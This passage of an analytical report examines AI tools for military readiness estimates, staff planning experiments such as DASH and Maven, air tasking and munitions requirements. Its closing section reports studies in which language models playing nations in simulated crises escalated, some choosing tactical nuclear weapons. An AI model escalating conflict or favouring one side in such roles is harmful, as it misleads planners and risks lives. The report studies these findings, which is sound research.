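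Military Times gives the example of asking the model how extending a squadron's deployment now will affect its maintenance in two years. The model draws on multiple databases, out of the hundreds that staff might otherwise spend weeks searching, and estimates the impact in minutes. The intended users, senior leaders, could still extend the deployment but arrange extra maintenance to limit the damage.

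Invented figures can show how such an effect arises. Suppose a squadron's aircraft each fly 40 hours a month when deployed and 20 at home. If the deployment is extended by three months, each aircraft flies 60 hours more than it would have at home, the equivalent of another three months of home flying. Overhauls that depend on flying hours then come due up to three months early. If the depot has no free places, some aircraft will wait, and the squadron will have fewer to train with before its next deployment.

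Each step adds uncertainty, because the depot may hire more mechanics or lose some. Officials planned to start with aviation maintenance, where records are relatively plentiful, and to have that part ready in spring 2023. They expected training to be the hardest part to model because its quality varies so much. Jackson also wanted to study how sexual harassment and unit cohesion affect readiness, but said the Pentagon lacked the data to confirm even that cohesive units perform better.

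Neither Military Times nor Defense One reports a test of the model's projections. A test would be harder without an agreed outcome to compare them with. In 2023 the Pentagon adopted a policy on "strategic readiness", which means building capability for future conflicts while still meeting current missions (Phillips, Pollmann and colleagues, *Risk Management of Strategic Readiness*, 2025). RAND's *Ready for Strategic Readiness?* found that the definition does not explain how to measure the policy's dimensions or how they interact. This problem applies to projections of overall readiness but not to projections of aircraft maintenance, which people can check by counting aircraft and overhauls.

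### Monument and the problem of two missing parts

Monument, the newer tool, is meant to show what is degrading a weapon system's readiness and how much a particular purchase would restore. Pentagon budget officials had complained for years about the lack of such estimates. *Improving Military Readiness* (2019), a briefing from the Pentagon's cost-assessment office (OSD CAPE), said that the services often cited readiness when asking for money without identifying root causes, and that the resulting spending had no clear return.

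*Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* (Luckenbaugh, 2026) reports how Patrick Kelleher, the Pentagon official in charge of materiel readiness, described Monument in May 2026. Monument produces specific estimates, for example that buying five kinds of part would raise the readiness of certain equipment by a given percentage in a given time. Kelleher wants the services, the Defense Logistics Agency and the Pentagon to agree on such figures and use them in budget negotiations, where officials have struggled to say "how much readiness your next marginal dollar will buy". The article says that Monument sorts weapon systems into categories, but it does not list the data Monument uses or report any test of its estimates.

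These estimates are harder than they look because one vehicle may lack several parts. Suppose that, of 30 idle vehicles, twelve lack only part A, eight lack only part B, and ten lack both. No vehicle needs more than one of either part.

| Purchase | Parts bought | Vehicles restored |
|---|---|---|
| Part A for every vehicle that lacks it | 22 | 12 |
| Part B for every vehicle that lacks it | 18 | 8 |
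| 13 of part A and 9 of part B | 22 | 21 |
| Both parts for every vehicle that lacks them | 40 | 30 |

Software that ranks parts one at a time would put A first, because A alone restores 12 vehicles and B alone only 8. If the service spends its budget of 22 parts entirely on A, it gets 12 vehicles back, and the other ten parts go into vehicles that still can't move without B. Buying 13 of A and 9 of B would repair all 20 vehicles that lack only one part and one vehicle that lacks both, for a total of 21.

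Adding up separate estimates doesn't work either. The separate gains from A and B total 20 vehicles, but buying both restores 30. If the software credits each part with every vehicle that lacks it, the total is 40, more than the number of idle vehicles. The software has to estimate the effect of buying the parts together. Kelleher's example of five parts bought together suggests that Monument may do this.

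The estimate should also allow for what mechanics could do without the purchase. The eight vehicles that lack only B have a working A. If mechanics moved the eight A parts into vehicles that lack only A, eight of the idle vehicles would run. The 22 new parts would still bring the total to 21, but the purchase would account for only 13 of them. Moving the parts would, however, take up mechanics' time, which is already short.

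### What a model learns from biased reports

A model trained to predict the status that units report will learn to repeat the units' errors. If it predicted the Bradleys' reported status perfectly, it would score 100 percent against the Army's records but be wrong about 96 of the 117 vehicles. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of reports, but if commanders' errors mostly overstate readiness, the model's will too, even with more data of the same kind.

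Reporting rules can also distort the data. Under the 2010 regulation, Army units that had recently returned from deployment had to report C-5, a rating for units undergoing a change directed by headquarters. Active units had to report it for 180 days and reserve units for a year, whatever their condition. GAO objected that leaders could not tell how ready those units were. A model trained on those ratings would learn to assign C-5 based on how long ago a unit returned.

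Developers could train the software on the four computed levels instead of the commander's final rating. That removes the effect of commanders' upgrades but keeps errors in vehicle status. Inspection results would be better training data, although there are far fewer of them.

### When a score brings money or blame

A measure also becomes less reliable once people gain or lose by it. If budgets depend partly on Monument's estimates, an office that wants money for part A has a reason to record vehicles that lack both parts as lacking only A. In the example, buying part A would then appear to restore 22 vehicles instead of 12.

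Fear of blame, by contrast, tends to make reports too favorable. A battalion commander whose superiors can look up any vehicle may put off recording a fault until after the review. The same fleet could then look worse in a budget request than in a commander's report. Surprise inspections by people from outside the unit would make both distortions riskier. The Pentagon could also publish the gain that Monument predicted for each purchase and the gain that followed, so that offices that habitually overpromise lose credibility.

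### Testing a model against inspections and exercises

The services would first have to measure how accurate units' own reports are. A Marine Corps spokesman told Marine Corps Times (2015) that the service had no internal process for doing this.

A fair test would start with a random sample of vehicles. The unit and the model would each assess which ones are ready, and inspectors who have seen neither assessment would then examine the vehicles using a single definition of readiness. Suppose the two assessments differ on 40 vehicles, and the inspectors' findings match the model's on 28 of them and the unit's on 12. If the unit and the model were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2 percent of the time.

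Inspectors should also examine vehicles for which the model's rating matches the unit's. A model that uses the unit's own records will often repeat the unit's mistakes, and its ratings might have matched the unit's for all 117 Bradleys. Even a small sample can reveal serious problems. When the inspector general's office examined 35 Humvees and howitzers due to go to Ukraine from another Army stockpile, 31 were not ready.

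Existing inspections are a weaker basis for a test because higher-level commanders choose the topics, not random selection. One infantry battalion's inspection may therefore cover arms rooms and training calendars but little about vehicles. The Army also dropped follow-up inspections in 2018 to reduce the burden on commanders and restored them in 2023, according to the U.S. Army's *Army IG updates mandatory Organizational Inspection Program*. Records from the years between will therefore show less about whether units fixed their problems.

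Exercises can test what an inspection can't, such as whether a crew can use its vehicle well. Before an exercise, the commander and the model could each predict how many vehicles will still be running on the tenth day and which tasks the unit will perform to standard. Outside observers would then record what happened. Units often prepare hard for a large exercise, so the predictions should use data from just before it starts. The weather and the opposing force also affect the results, so a service would need to compare many exercises to tell whether the model or the commanders predicted better.

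The deployment model needs a longer test, but the Pentagon may already have the data for one. If the aviation version was ready in spring 2023 as planned, the period covered by its first two-year projections ended in spring 2025. Analysts could check those projections against the squadrons' maintenance records and see whether they were more accurate than a simple forecast that each squadron's condition would not change.

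## How good are AI advisers at drafting plans for a commander's staff?

AI tools can draft candidate plans in seconds, while a military staff may need 15 minutes or more. In one US Air Force experiment, 97 percent of the best tool's plans were workable, compared with 48 percent of the human planners'. Those scores measure whether a plan could work, which is a lower standard than whether it would succeed against an enemy.

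### From a mission to an order

A commander's staff first works out what higher headquarters wants and what troops, supplies and time are available. The officers then draft several candidate plans, which the military calls courses of action. They check that each plan is feasible, play it through against the enemy's likely responses, compare the results and recommend one. Once the commander has chosen, the staff writes the orders.

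Suppose a brigade has to cross a river by Friday. Software can gather reports on bridges, fuel and enemy positions, and propose crossing sites. It can check whether each option is feasible, for example by flagging a route that would put a 60-tonne tank on a bridge rated for 40 tonnes. It can then compare the options by speed and risk. After the commander decides, it can fill in times, routes and radio frequencies.

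### Optimisation, simulation and language models

Optimisation searches for the use of resources that best meets a stated goal. Suppose two cargo aircraft each have to supply a different island, with these chances of arriving on time:

| | North island | South island |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | 90% | 80% |
| Aircraft B | 70% | 20% |

If aircraft A flies north because that is its best route, aircraft B has to fly south, and an average of 1.1 deliveries arrive on time. Swapping their routes raises the average to 1.5. With ten aircraft and ten islands, there are more than 3.6 million possible assignments, but standard algorithms can find the best one almost instantly.

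The better plan depends on the goal, which a person has to set. If an on-time delivery to the north island matters more than three times as much as one to the south, sending A north becomes better.

Simulation runs a plan many times with chance events to estimate how it might turn out. If a convoy must cross three bridges and each has an independent 90 percent chance of being open, it gets through in about 73 percent of the runs. Simulation can test a plan but doesn't write one, and its results are only as accurate as the assumed probabilities.

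Language models can draft a plan from a commander's guidance written in ordinary English, without anyone first turning the problem into equations. But a plausible sentence they write about fuel or range may be false, a problem AIAM's developers also met with repair manuals. A sensible design would use a language model to read the guidance and suggest options, an optimiser to work out the timetable, and a simulation to look for ways the plan might fail.

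### Six functions of a decision support system

Drafting options is only one part of what planning software does. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define an AI decision support system by six functions:

| Function | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Ingest | Collects reports, imagery, positions and supply data, and connects them in one continually updated store |
| Generate | Produces information and options suited to a particular user |
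| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and change the order of their work |
| Automate | Drafts and sends messages and orders once a person has decided |
| Share | Gives each user or ally the information they may see |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing systems, so that nobody has to retype it |

Five of the six mostly save clerical work. The Air Force's experiments mainly tested the other one, generating options.

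### The DASH experiments

The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Software teams build tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and the Air Force measures how the tools affect the managers' work.

| Round | Participants | Task | Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Five software teams; US and Canadian crews | Identify which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | The crews without tools, then with them | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions, errors on par |
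| Summer 2025 | Seven software teams; Air Force crews | Match a weapon to a target | People alone against people with tools | Ten options in about 8 seconds against three in about 16 minutes |
| September 2025 | Seven software teams; US, Canadian and British crews | Draft full courses of action | People against tools | People: about 19 minutes, 48% workable. Best tool: 97% workable |
| May 2026 | Seven software teams; US Air Force and Space Force crews | All three tasks in sequence | The same crews before they had the tools | Early trends only |
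| July 2026 | A joint US Air Force and Space Force crew | Battle management across services | Runs with and without tools | No figures |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that every crew in the first round worked without the tools before working with them. The second set of scenarios was similar to the first, so part of the improvement may have come from practice, though a little practice is unlikely to produce a sevenfold gain in speed. Having half the crews start with the tools would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the tools.

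The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the software in the second round was about as accurate as people. But within days, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the experiments, told reporters that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gave the example of the software proposing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

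Both accounts can be true, because people also make mistakes. For one tool, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and the Air Force said one change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. If one missing rule caused most of the errors, the tool would have repeated the same mistake whenever that rule mattered. Such errors are easy to fix once somebody notices them, but until then they can affect every plan a headquarters produces under the same conditions, such as cloudy weather.

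### Where the 97 and 48 percent come from

In the third round, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the crews typically took 19 minutes to produce a course of action, and evaluators considered 48 percent of their options "viable and tactically valid". The tools could produce theirs in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were valid.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, gave reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training. Most were used to air operations, but some problems involved cyber or electronic warfare, and in one they had to protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship. They had an hour and about 20 pages of new material to remember, and the organisers kept them under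 pressure. They also worked with unclassified approximations of their usual data. The crews would probably have scored higher on familiar problems with familiar equipment.

The tools were new to the scenario too, but the best one had more help from the company behind it, which had cleaned up the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The 97 percent therefore reflects both the software and that preparation, which a staff at war may not have people free to do.

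The published comparison is also between the best of several tools and a typical human result. If seven equally good tools each produced valid plans 85 percent of the time, and evaluators scored 30 plans from each, luck alone would raise the top score to about 93 percent on average. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores or the number of plans behind each percentage. A commander buying one tool should want it retested on new problems, because part of a winning score is often luck.

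The third round included little testing of weather, which had caused errors in the second. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so staff announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. A tool that can reroute aircraft around a closed airfield may still choose the wrong sensor for cloudy weather.

Despite these limits, the experiment supports using such tools for first drafts. People under pressure can forget details of a briefing that software retains, and real crises also force people to work on unfamiliar problems. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a battle manager who took part, described some of the tools' output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

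### Checking takes longer than drafting

In the second round, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to get through one problem. Many of the solutions may also have been near-duplicates, such as the same aircraft taking off a minute later, so the number of distinct options would be a more useful measure.

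If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan properly, checking ten takes 20 minutes, which is longer than the crews took to write three. If 70 percent of the plans are sound and the officer stops at the first sound one, checking takes just under three minutes on average. The tool therefore saves the most time when any workable plan will do, and much less when the staff wants the best one.

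Reviewers also miss faults. If a tool drafts 100 plans, 70 of them sound, a reviewer who catches 80 percent of the faulty ones will accept 76 plans, six of them faulty. If 97 of the 100 are sound, the same reviewer will accept fewer than one faulty plan on average. Better drafts therefore greatly reduce the number of faulty plans accepted, provided the reviewer keeps checking with the same care.

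Software will have to choose which few of the 300 options to display. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund distinguishes two arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person helps to build the decision. With a human on the loop, the computer makes, ranks and sequences the recommendations, and the person makes some final decisions. A commander in the second arrangement may never see a good option that the software ranked 40th.

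### Chaining the tools together

The May 2026 round linked three tools, often from different companies, so that one tool's output became the next one's input. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could complete five or six in that time with the software. The two results were a week apart, and in that week the crew had practised and developers sitting behind the operators had adjusted the tools in response to their comments. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

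Errors can accumulate along such a chain. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time and nobody corrects anything between them, the chain is right about 73 percent of the time. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps that the Air Force lists for turning a problem into an executable plan. If the 13 steps were independent and each was right 97 percent of the time, the plan would be correct about 67 percent of the time. A human check between steps, or software that detects an earlier tool's error, would raise that figure.

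The July round added changes to the rules of engagement partway through a scenario, and compared runs with and without the companies' tools. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no speeds or error rates. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be more realistic but harder to score, because experienced evaluators may disagree about whether a risky plan is good.

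### An enemy that responds

Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of war, to argue that a plan can be valid on paper and still fail. Each side reacts to the other, information is often wrong, and courage and luck affect the result, so nobody can calculate the outcome from numbers of troops and weapons. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, wants staffs to use AI as a tool while people keep the final judgement.

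A poor measure of success can also lead to worse plans. During the Vietnam War, the Pentagon tracked progress by counting enemy dead, and units exaggerated their counts to please superiors. In a later study that Gallitelli cites, only 2 percent of American commanders considered the count an effective measure. An optimiser told to maximise the count would have searched for the plan with the highest one, whether or not it brought the war closer to an end.

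Supporters of AI planning can fairly reply that human staffs face the same uncertainty and use crude measures too. A useful experiment would test which copes better with a surprise. An opposing team would see a plan's first moves and respond, crews with and without the software would then replan, and evaluators would score the outcome of the simulated fight. Running each scenario many times, with the crews swapping tools, would reduce the effect of luck. Even then, an exercise would not reproduce the fear and exhaustion of a real war.

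### Language models and China's experiments

DASH provides little evidence about language models in particular, because the Air Force didn't name the companies or report scores by type of software. Gallitelli's case study is COA-GPT, an experimental planner that uses a language model to quickly generate several courses of action. Gallitelli's main concerns about such systems are that a staff can't see how the model reached its answer (opacity) and that the model may learn accidental details of past examples that don't apply to the next battle (overfitting).

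Ohlund said that the team observed no hallucinations, or fabricated outputs, in the third DASH round. That is encouraging, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many plans the team checked. If reviewers find none in 100 plans, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. The organisers had also given every tool a defined set of weapon data, which tends to reduce fabrication. Ohlund remained wary of language models that may not know military jargon and acronyms.

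The Maven targeting system already includes language models. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, they let users ask questions in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections, and a former Maven technology chief said they can help analysts develop courses of action. A 2023 video from Palantir, Maven's main software company, shows an assistant proposing courses of action, but the video illustrated planned features and is not evidence that the proposals were good.

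A simple test for a language-model planner would be to change one fact, such as whether a bridge is open, and see whether the plan changes where it should and nowhere else. A separate program could then check distances, fuel and timings, so the score wouldn't depend on how convincing the plan sounds.

There is much less public evidence on China than on the United States. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention Chinese experiments with decision support systems at the strategic and tactical levels, but they report no tasks, scores or comparisons with human staffs. We can conclude that China is interested in the technology, but not whether its planning software is better or worse than the American tools.

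### The work of 2,000 people

The best-known claim about AI in military staffs is that Maven let 20 people do work that had once taken 2,000. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. The study is based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, and on observation of one development exercise.

Probasco reports that a 20-person targeting cell in the Scarlet Dragon exercise series matched the performance of a cell backed by 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The series begins with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets. Probasco leaves out the details of how soldiers use Maven because it is still in operation, so outsiders can't tell which measure of performance matched.

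The claim compares the number of people each cell needed for roughly the same output. It does not measure how often either cell chose correctly. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, has said that before such tools, people spent about 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. If software did all the assembling, about 60 people could do the analysis that 2,000 did before. Most of the staffing gain could therefore come from less copying between systems, with no improvement in judgement.

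The count of 20 also leaves out company staff who worked on the system. At least 21 software and AI companies helped develop it, and some of their engineers worked alongside the soldiers during the exercises. One group of engineers can serve many headquarters, so the system still saves staff, but a service that cut 1,980 posts because of the claim would probably have to restore some of them.

Hvylya, a news site summarising The Economist, reports a smaller reduction in staff claimed by retired Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led Maven's development at the corps. He said that with Maven, a staff a tenth of the usual size could plan something as large as the Iraq War. That would mean 200 people instead of 2,000, ten times as many as in the better-known claim. The two figures may describe different tasks, since planning a whole operation involves much more than finding targets.

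Army leaders hope that Maven will eventually support 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds. The Army could test whether the decisions are good by running exercises in which the organisers know the right answers, and counting wrong choices and missed targets with and without the software.

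### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

A day of American air operations takes about three days to plan. The main product is the air tasking order, a document that lists every mission for a 24-hour period, with its aircraft, call signs, timings and refuelling. The 72-hour timeline dates from the Vietnam War. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose AI support for four parts of the process:

| Part | Hours before flying begins | What software could do | What still needs judgement |
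|---|---|---|---|
| Target list | 60 to 36 | Keep one current list for every headquarters | Which targets matter most, and which are off limits |
| Choosing weapons | 48 to 18, with allocation | Gather data on available weapons, aircraft and crews | Which weapon suits each target, and how to fly the mission |
| Allocation | 48 to 18, with weapons | Assign and schedule aircraft, tankers and escorts | Which missions to drop if aircraft are short |
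| Writing the orders | 18 to 12 | Fill in call signs, frequencies, refuelling times and standard formats | Final review and approval |

Senior commanders set the day's objectives earlier, between 72 and 60 hours ahead. Software can collect information for them, but it can't decide the campaign's purpose. After the orders go out, units have about 12 hours to prepare. Staffs assess the results during and after the flying.

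Compiling the target list mostly requires good record-keeping. Staffs have kept it in spreadsheets and slides, and different headquarters may hold different versions. If one headquarters moves a site to the no-strike list while another works from yesterday's copy, aircraft may bomb that site. A single shared list would reduce this risk without any AI-generated plan, but an error in that list would reach everyone.

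Allocation is the best candidate for automation because it resembles the cargo aircraft problem on a larger scale. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare it to the scheduling that parcel companies do every day. They estimate that allocation, which now takes 12 to 18 hours, might take a few hours with automation, including human review. Parcel companies don't have to plan for enemy attacks on their depots, however, and most parcels can arrive separately. A strike may need its tanker, escort and jamming aircraft at the same time, so losing one tanker can cancel several missions.

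Software would help most with late changes. The target list closes 36 hours before flying begins, and adding a target after that may mean moving aircraft, tankers and crews throughout the plan. One of the two authors repeatedly saw General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, become frustrated by the delay. An optimiser could recalculate everything in minutes, but the highest-scoring plan might change 150 missions and be only slightly better than one that changes ten. Crews who have already studied a route need time to prepare for another, so the software should lower a plan's score for each mission it changes.

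Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would leave the choice of weapons mainly to experienced people. They doubt that AI can do it reliably, since it might, for example, choose an infrared weapon in cloudy weather. Writing the orders is much easier to automate, because the formats are rigid and Air Force software already generates the documents from the master plan.

Suppose software cuts allocation from 15 hours to three and writing the orders from six hours to one. If nothing else changes, the cycle falls from 72 hours to 55. Reaching 24 hours would also require faster decisions about objectives, targets and weapons, where human judgement takes up more of the time. If the commander spent five of the 17 saved hours checking the plan, the cycle would still be 12 hours shorter than it is now.

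## Can AI say what forces and weapons a country will need?

AI can calculate what a hypothetical war would use up and show how much the answer depends on each assumption. It can't determine which war a country will have to fight, and there have been too few real wars to check its long-range estimates. Official force requirements have the same weaknesses, so AI can still improve them by exposing bad calculations and fragile assumptions.

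### How planners arrive at a number

Planners base a force requirement on a scenario, such as an attack on an ally in 2031. They make assumptions about the enemy, then estimate the forces and weapons they would need, using a campaign model, which simulates a whole war, or a wargame, in which people play the opposing sides. Leaders decide how much risk of running short they will accept, and the budget limits what they can buy.

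The American process for munitions is a good example because the Pentagon has published its rules. The Department of Defense's *DoD Munitions Requirements Process (MRP)* (2009), an instruction last amended in 2018, sets out a two-year cycle:

| Step | Who does it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The Pentagon's policy office, with the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The wars to plan for and the main assumptions |
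| Enemy | The Defense Intelligence Agency | An estimate of enemy forces and how fast they could replace losses |
| Targets | Regional commanders for the near term, the Chairman for later years | A share of the enemy's forces for each service to destroy |
| Calculation | The services | The munitions needed for those targets and for other purposes |
| Risk | Regional commanders and the Chairman | The danger from any gap between the requirement and expected stocks |
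| Budget | The services | Purchases that balance the requirement, stocks and cost |

The "other purposes" are current operations, a strategic reserve, and training and testing. The services calculate the near-term requirement twice, once assuming unlimited stocks, to find the munitions they would ideally use, and once with the stocks they have, so that commanders can judge the risk to their plans.

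Commanders may also change the number of targets in case a plan's main assumptions are wrong, as long as they explain why. The requirement therefore includes judgements about risk before anyone discusses the budget.

### How the length of a war changes the answer

Suppose a country needs interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming missiles and drones. Planners expect a 30-day war in which the enemy fires 40 missiles or drones a day for ten days, then ten a day for the remaining 20 days after losing most of its launchers, for a total of 600. If the defenders fire two interceptors at each, they need 1,200, plus 300 for other commitments and training.

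| Assumptions | Interceptors for the war | Total requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day war | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| 60-day war, with 30 more days of light fire | 1,800 | 2,100 |
| 60-day war, with both phases twice as long | 2,400 | 2,700 |
| 30-day war, three interceptors at each target | 1,800 | 2,100 |
| Two 30-day wars at once | 2,400 | 2,700 |

Doubling the length of the war raises the total by 40 percent if the extra month is quiet and by 80 percent if the heavy fire also lasts twice as long. At an invented price of $4 million per interceptor, the difference between the two totals is $2.4 billion.

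The U.S. Code's *Armed forces* section on munitions requirements makes each service report to Congress every year what it would need if every applicable war plan lasted twice as long. The statute lets planners choose the rate of fire, so two services could double the length of the same war and get very different increases. In December 2025 Congress required the report to include an estimate of allies' demand as well.

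Real requirements can change even more than the invented one. In April 2025 an Army panel raised its purchase goal for the most advanced Patriot interceptor from 3,376 to 13,773, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Army Pushes for Massive Boost in Patriot Missile Inventory* (2025). *PAC-3 MSE MSAR* (2023), a Department of Defense report on the programme, explains that the Army had been considering an increase because of growing US and global demand. The higher goal doesn't guarantee funding for the extra interceptors.

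A forecast of weapons needs can depend more on the choice of scenario than on the war's length. The United States used about $24 billion worth of seven major munitions in the first seven weeks of its 2026 war with Iran, according to *The Iran war drained U.S. missile stocks needed to deter China* (John, 2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, judged the remaining stocks sufficient for any plausible course of that war. But they were too small for a war in the western Pacific, where CSIS saw a "window of vulnerability," as the Washington Examiner's *Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years* reports.

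### More scenarios and cheaper mixes

Wargames with human players are slow, so planners can try only a few sets of assumptions. In June 2026 the Mitchell Institute, an airpower research group, spent three days testing an imagined US Air Force of 2036 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026, *Rebuilding the U.S. Air Force for Multi-Theater Conflict*). Software can run a simpler game far more often. A retired Army modelling officer used AI-assisted coding to run a logistics wargame 1,000 times (Chretien, 2026, *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times*).

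Repeated runs help most when planners vary the assumptions. If they change only the random outcomes, they get a precise average based on assumptions that may be wrong. Suppose a model's runs use 1,200 interceptors on average, and the number varies by about 300 from one run to the next. After 1,000 runs, the average is accurate to within about 20 interceptors, given the assumptions. If the real enemy fires 50 percent more missiles than planners assumed, the estimate is still 600 too low.

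Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory is building *GenWar Sim* to make such experiments easier. The software connects language models to AFSIM, a physics-based simulation of aircraft, sensors and weapons. A planner can describe a change in ordinary English, and AFSIM calculates its effects. The laboratory planned to open its GenWar lab in 2026, with AI agents playing staff advisers and enemy leaders, according to Army Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025).

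The Air Force wants AI to play both sides in wargames too. In November 2025 it asked companies for wargames in which AI agents represent "every entity" and respond to events on their own. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that a year later the Air Force's director of studies, Eliahu Niewood, said it definitely planned to use AI for the American side and its opponents. He also said that nobody really knows how to include the fog of war, the confusion and missing information that commanders face, and suggested that AI "personas" of commanders might help.

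A persona can only be as accurate as the evidence behind it. China hasn't recently fought a major regional war that the United States could observe, so an AI Chinese general would have to be based on writings, exercises and analysts' guesses. It could still help American planners find moves they had missed, but they might mistake its choices for a forecast.

Software can also search for a cheaper mix of weapons. Suppose 400 of the 600 expected attacks are drones, and a second kind of interceptor costs $500,000 but can hit only drones. Buying enough $4 million interceptors to take two shots at every target would cost $4.8 billion. Buying 800 of the cheaper kind and 400 of the expensive kind would provide the same number of shots at each target for $2 billion.

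The cheapest mix depends heavily on what the enemy does. If the enemy learns of the mix and fires 300 missiles and 300 drones instead, the defenders will have no interceptors left for the last 100 missiles. Another 200 expensive interceptors would cover both cases and bring the cost to $2.8 billion, still well below the original. An optimiser should therefore look for a mix that works across many scenarios, including those where an opponent tries to exploit it.

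### The wargame at Fort Leavenworth

The US Army Command and General Staff College in Kansas, which trains mid-career officers, has reported one of the more detailed trials. On 12 November 2025, 32 officers used an AI tool to test their plans for an imaginary campaign in the Indo-Pacific. Timothy Williams, Anthony Joyce and four students described the results in *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (Small Wars Journal, January 2026).

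In each turn, the officers entered their units' tasks and locations in a spreadsheet. A language model then wrote an account of 800 to 1,200 words, with estimated losses, fuel levels and new intelligence. The officers spent about a minute checking it, corrected any errors they found and started the next turn.

They completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups without the tool finished one or two. Williams and colleagues call this a fivefold gain, but they also write that the two groups of 16 officers completed nine turns "in total". If that figure combines both groups' turns, each group completed four or five, little more than twice as many as the fastest group without the tool.

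They also equate the nine turns with 900 ordinary ones, because the tool ran hundreds of random trials within each turn. This overstates the benefit, since the trials varied the outcomes of the same decisions. In 900 ordinary turns, the officers could have made 900 sets of decisions and seen how the enemy responded.

The tool may have been most useful for tracking supplies. In the sixth turn, it identified a fuel shortage at a forward base that the officers planning supplies hadn't noticed. Officers with the tool also identified "40% more risks and branches" than the other groups, but the article gives no counts and doesn't explain who decided what counted as a risk. Some of the extra risks may be trivial. The people reporting the results had built the tool, so the test would be worth repeating with independent scoring.

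The officers had to correct the model repeatedly. It underestimated how many missiles the enemy would fire at once, and earlier versions had shown an "unacceptable" bias towards the American side. The same error could also distort force planning. In the interceptor example, a model that underestimated enemy fire by a quarter would recommend 900 interceptors for the war instead of 1,200.

The officers at Fort Leavenworth could check the model against tables of missile effectiveness, but people planning for 2036 will have no such tables for weapons that don't exist yet.

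### Language models and human experts

If a model playing an enemy is too aggressive, the estimate of the forces and weapons a country needs would be too high, and if it makes peace too readily, the estimate would be too low. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how language models behave in a crisis.

In an early experiment, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models play eight nations over 14 simulated days. They tested five models in three situations: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. The models chose from a fixed list of actions, which the researchers scored by severity. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) later summarized the results, reporting that all the models tended to escalate and none brought tensions down over the course of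 a simulation.

The same paper describes another experiment, in which a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have replaced all of these, so their scores are out of date, but the gap still matters. A ministry that changed its software supplier might get a simulated enemy that behaves differently, and therefore a different estimate of the forces and weapons it needs.

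In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then used language models to simulate the teams' responses. The simulated responses broadly matched the experts', but individual actions and strategic tendencies differed significantly.

Broad agreement is of limited use for planning stocks, because two teams might both decide to defend an ally but one might fire 50 long-range missiles and the other 500. The simulated discussions among team members also had what the researchers call a "farcical harmony". On a real staff, the most valuable contribution may be an officer's objection that the fuel won't arrive.

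More recent experiments have produced conflicting results on escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From*, League and Dawson (2026) report Kenneth Payne's finding that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. They also ran their own game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The AI players avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one side, Red, received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after the organisers gave Red the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

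League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, but their results still suggest a real difference from Payne's experiment. If their first version had shared Payne's 95 percent rate of nuclear use, the chance of three runs without it would be about one in 8,000. The cause of the difference is unclear because Payne's models had both specified goals and a menu of actions, while the players in League and Dawson's first two versions had neither. A larger experiment could run all four combinations, with or without goals and with or without a menu, perhaps 50 times each.

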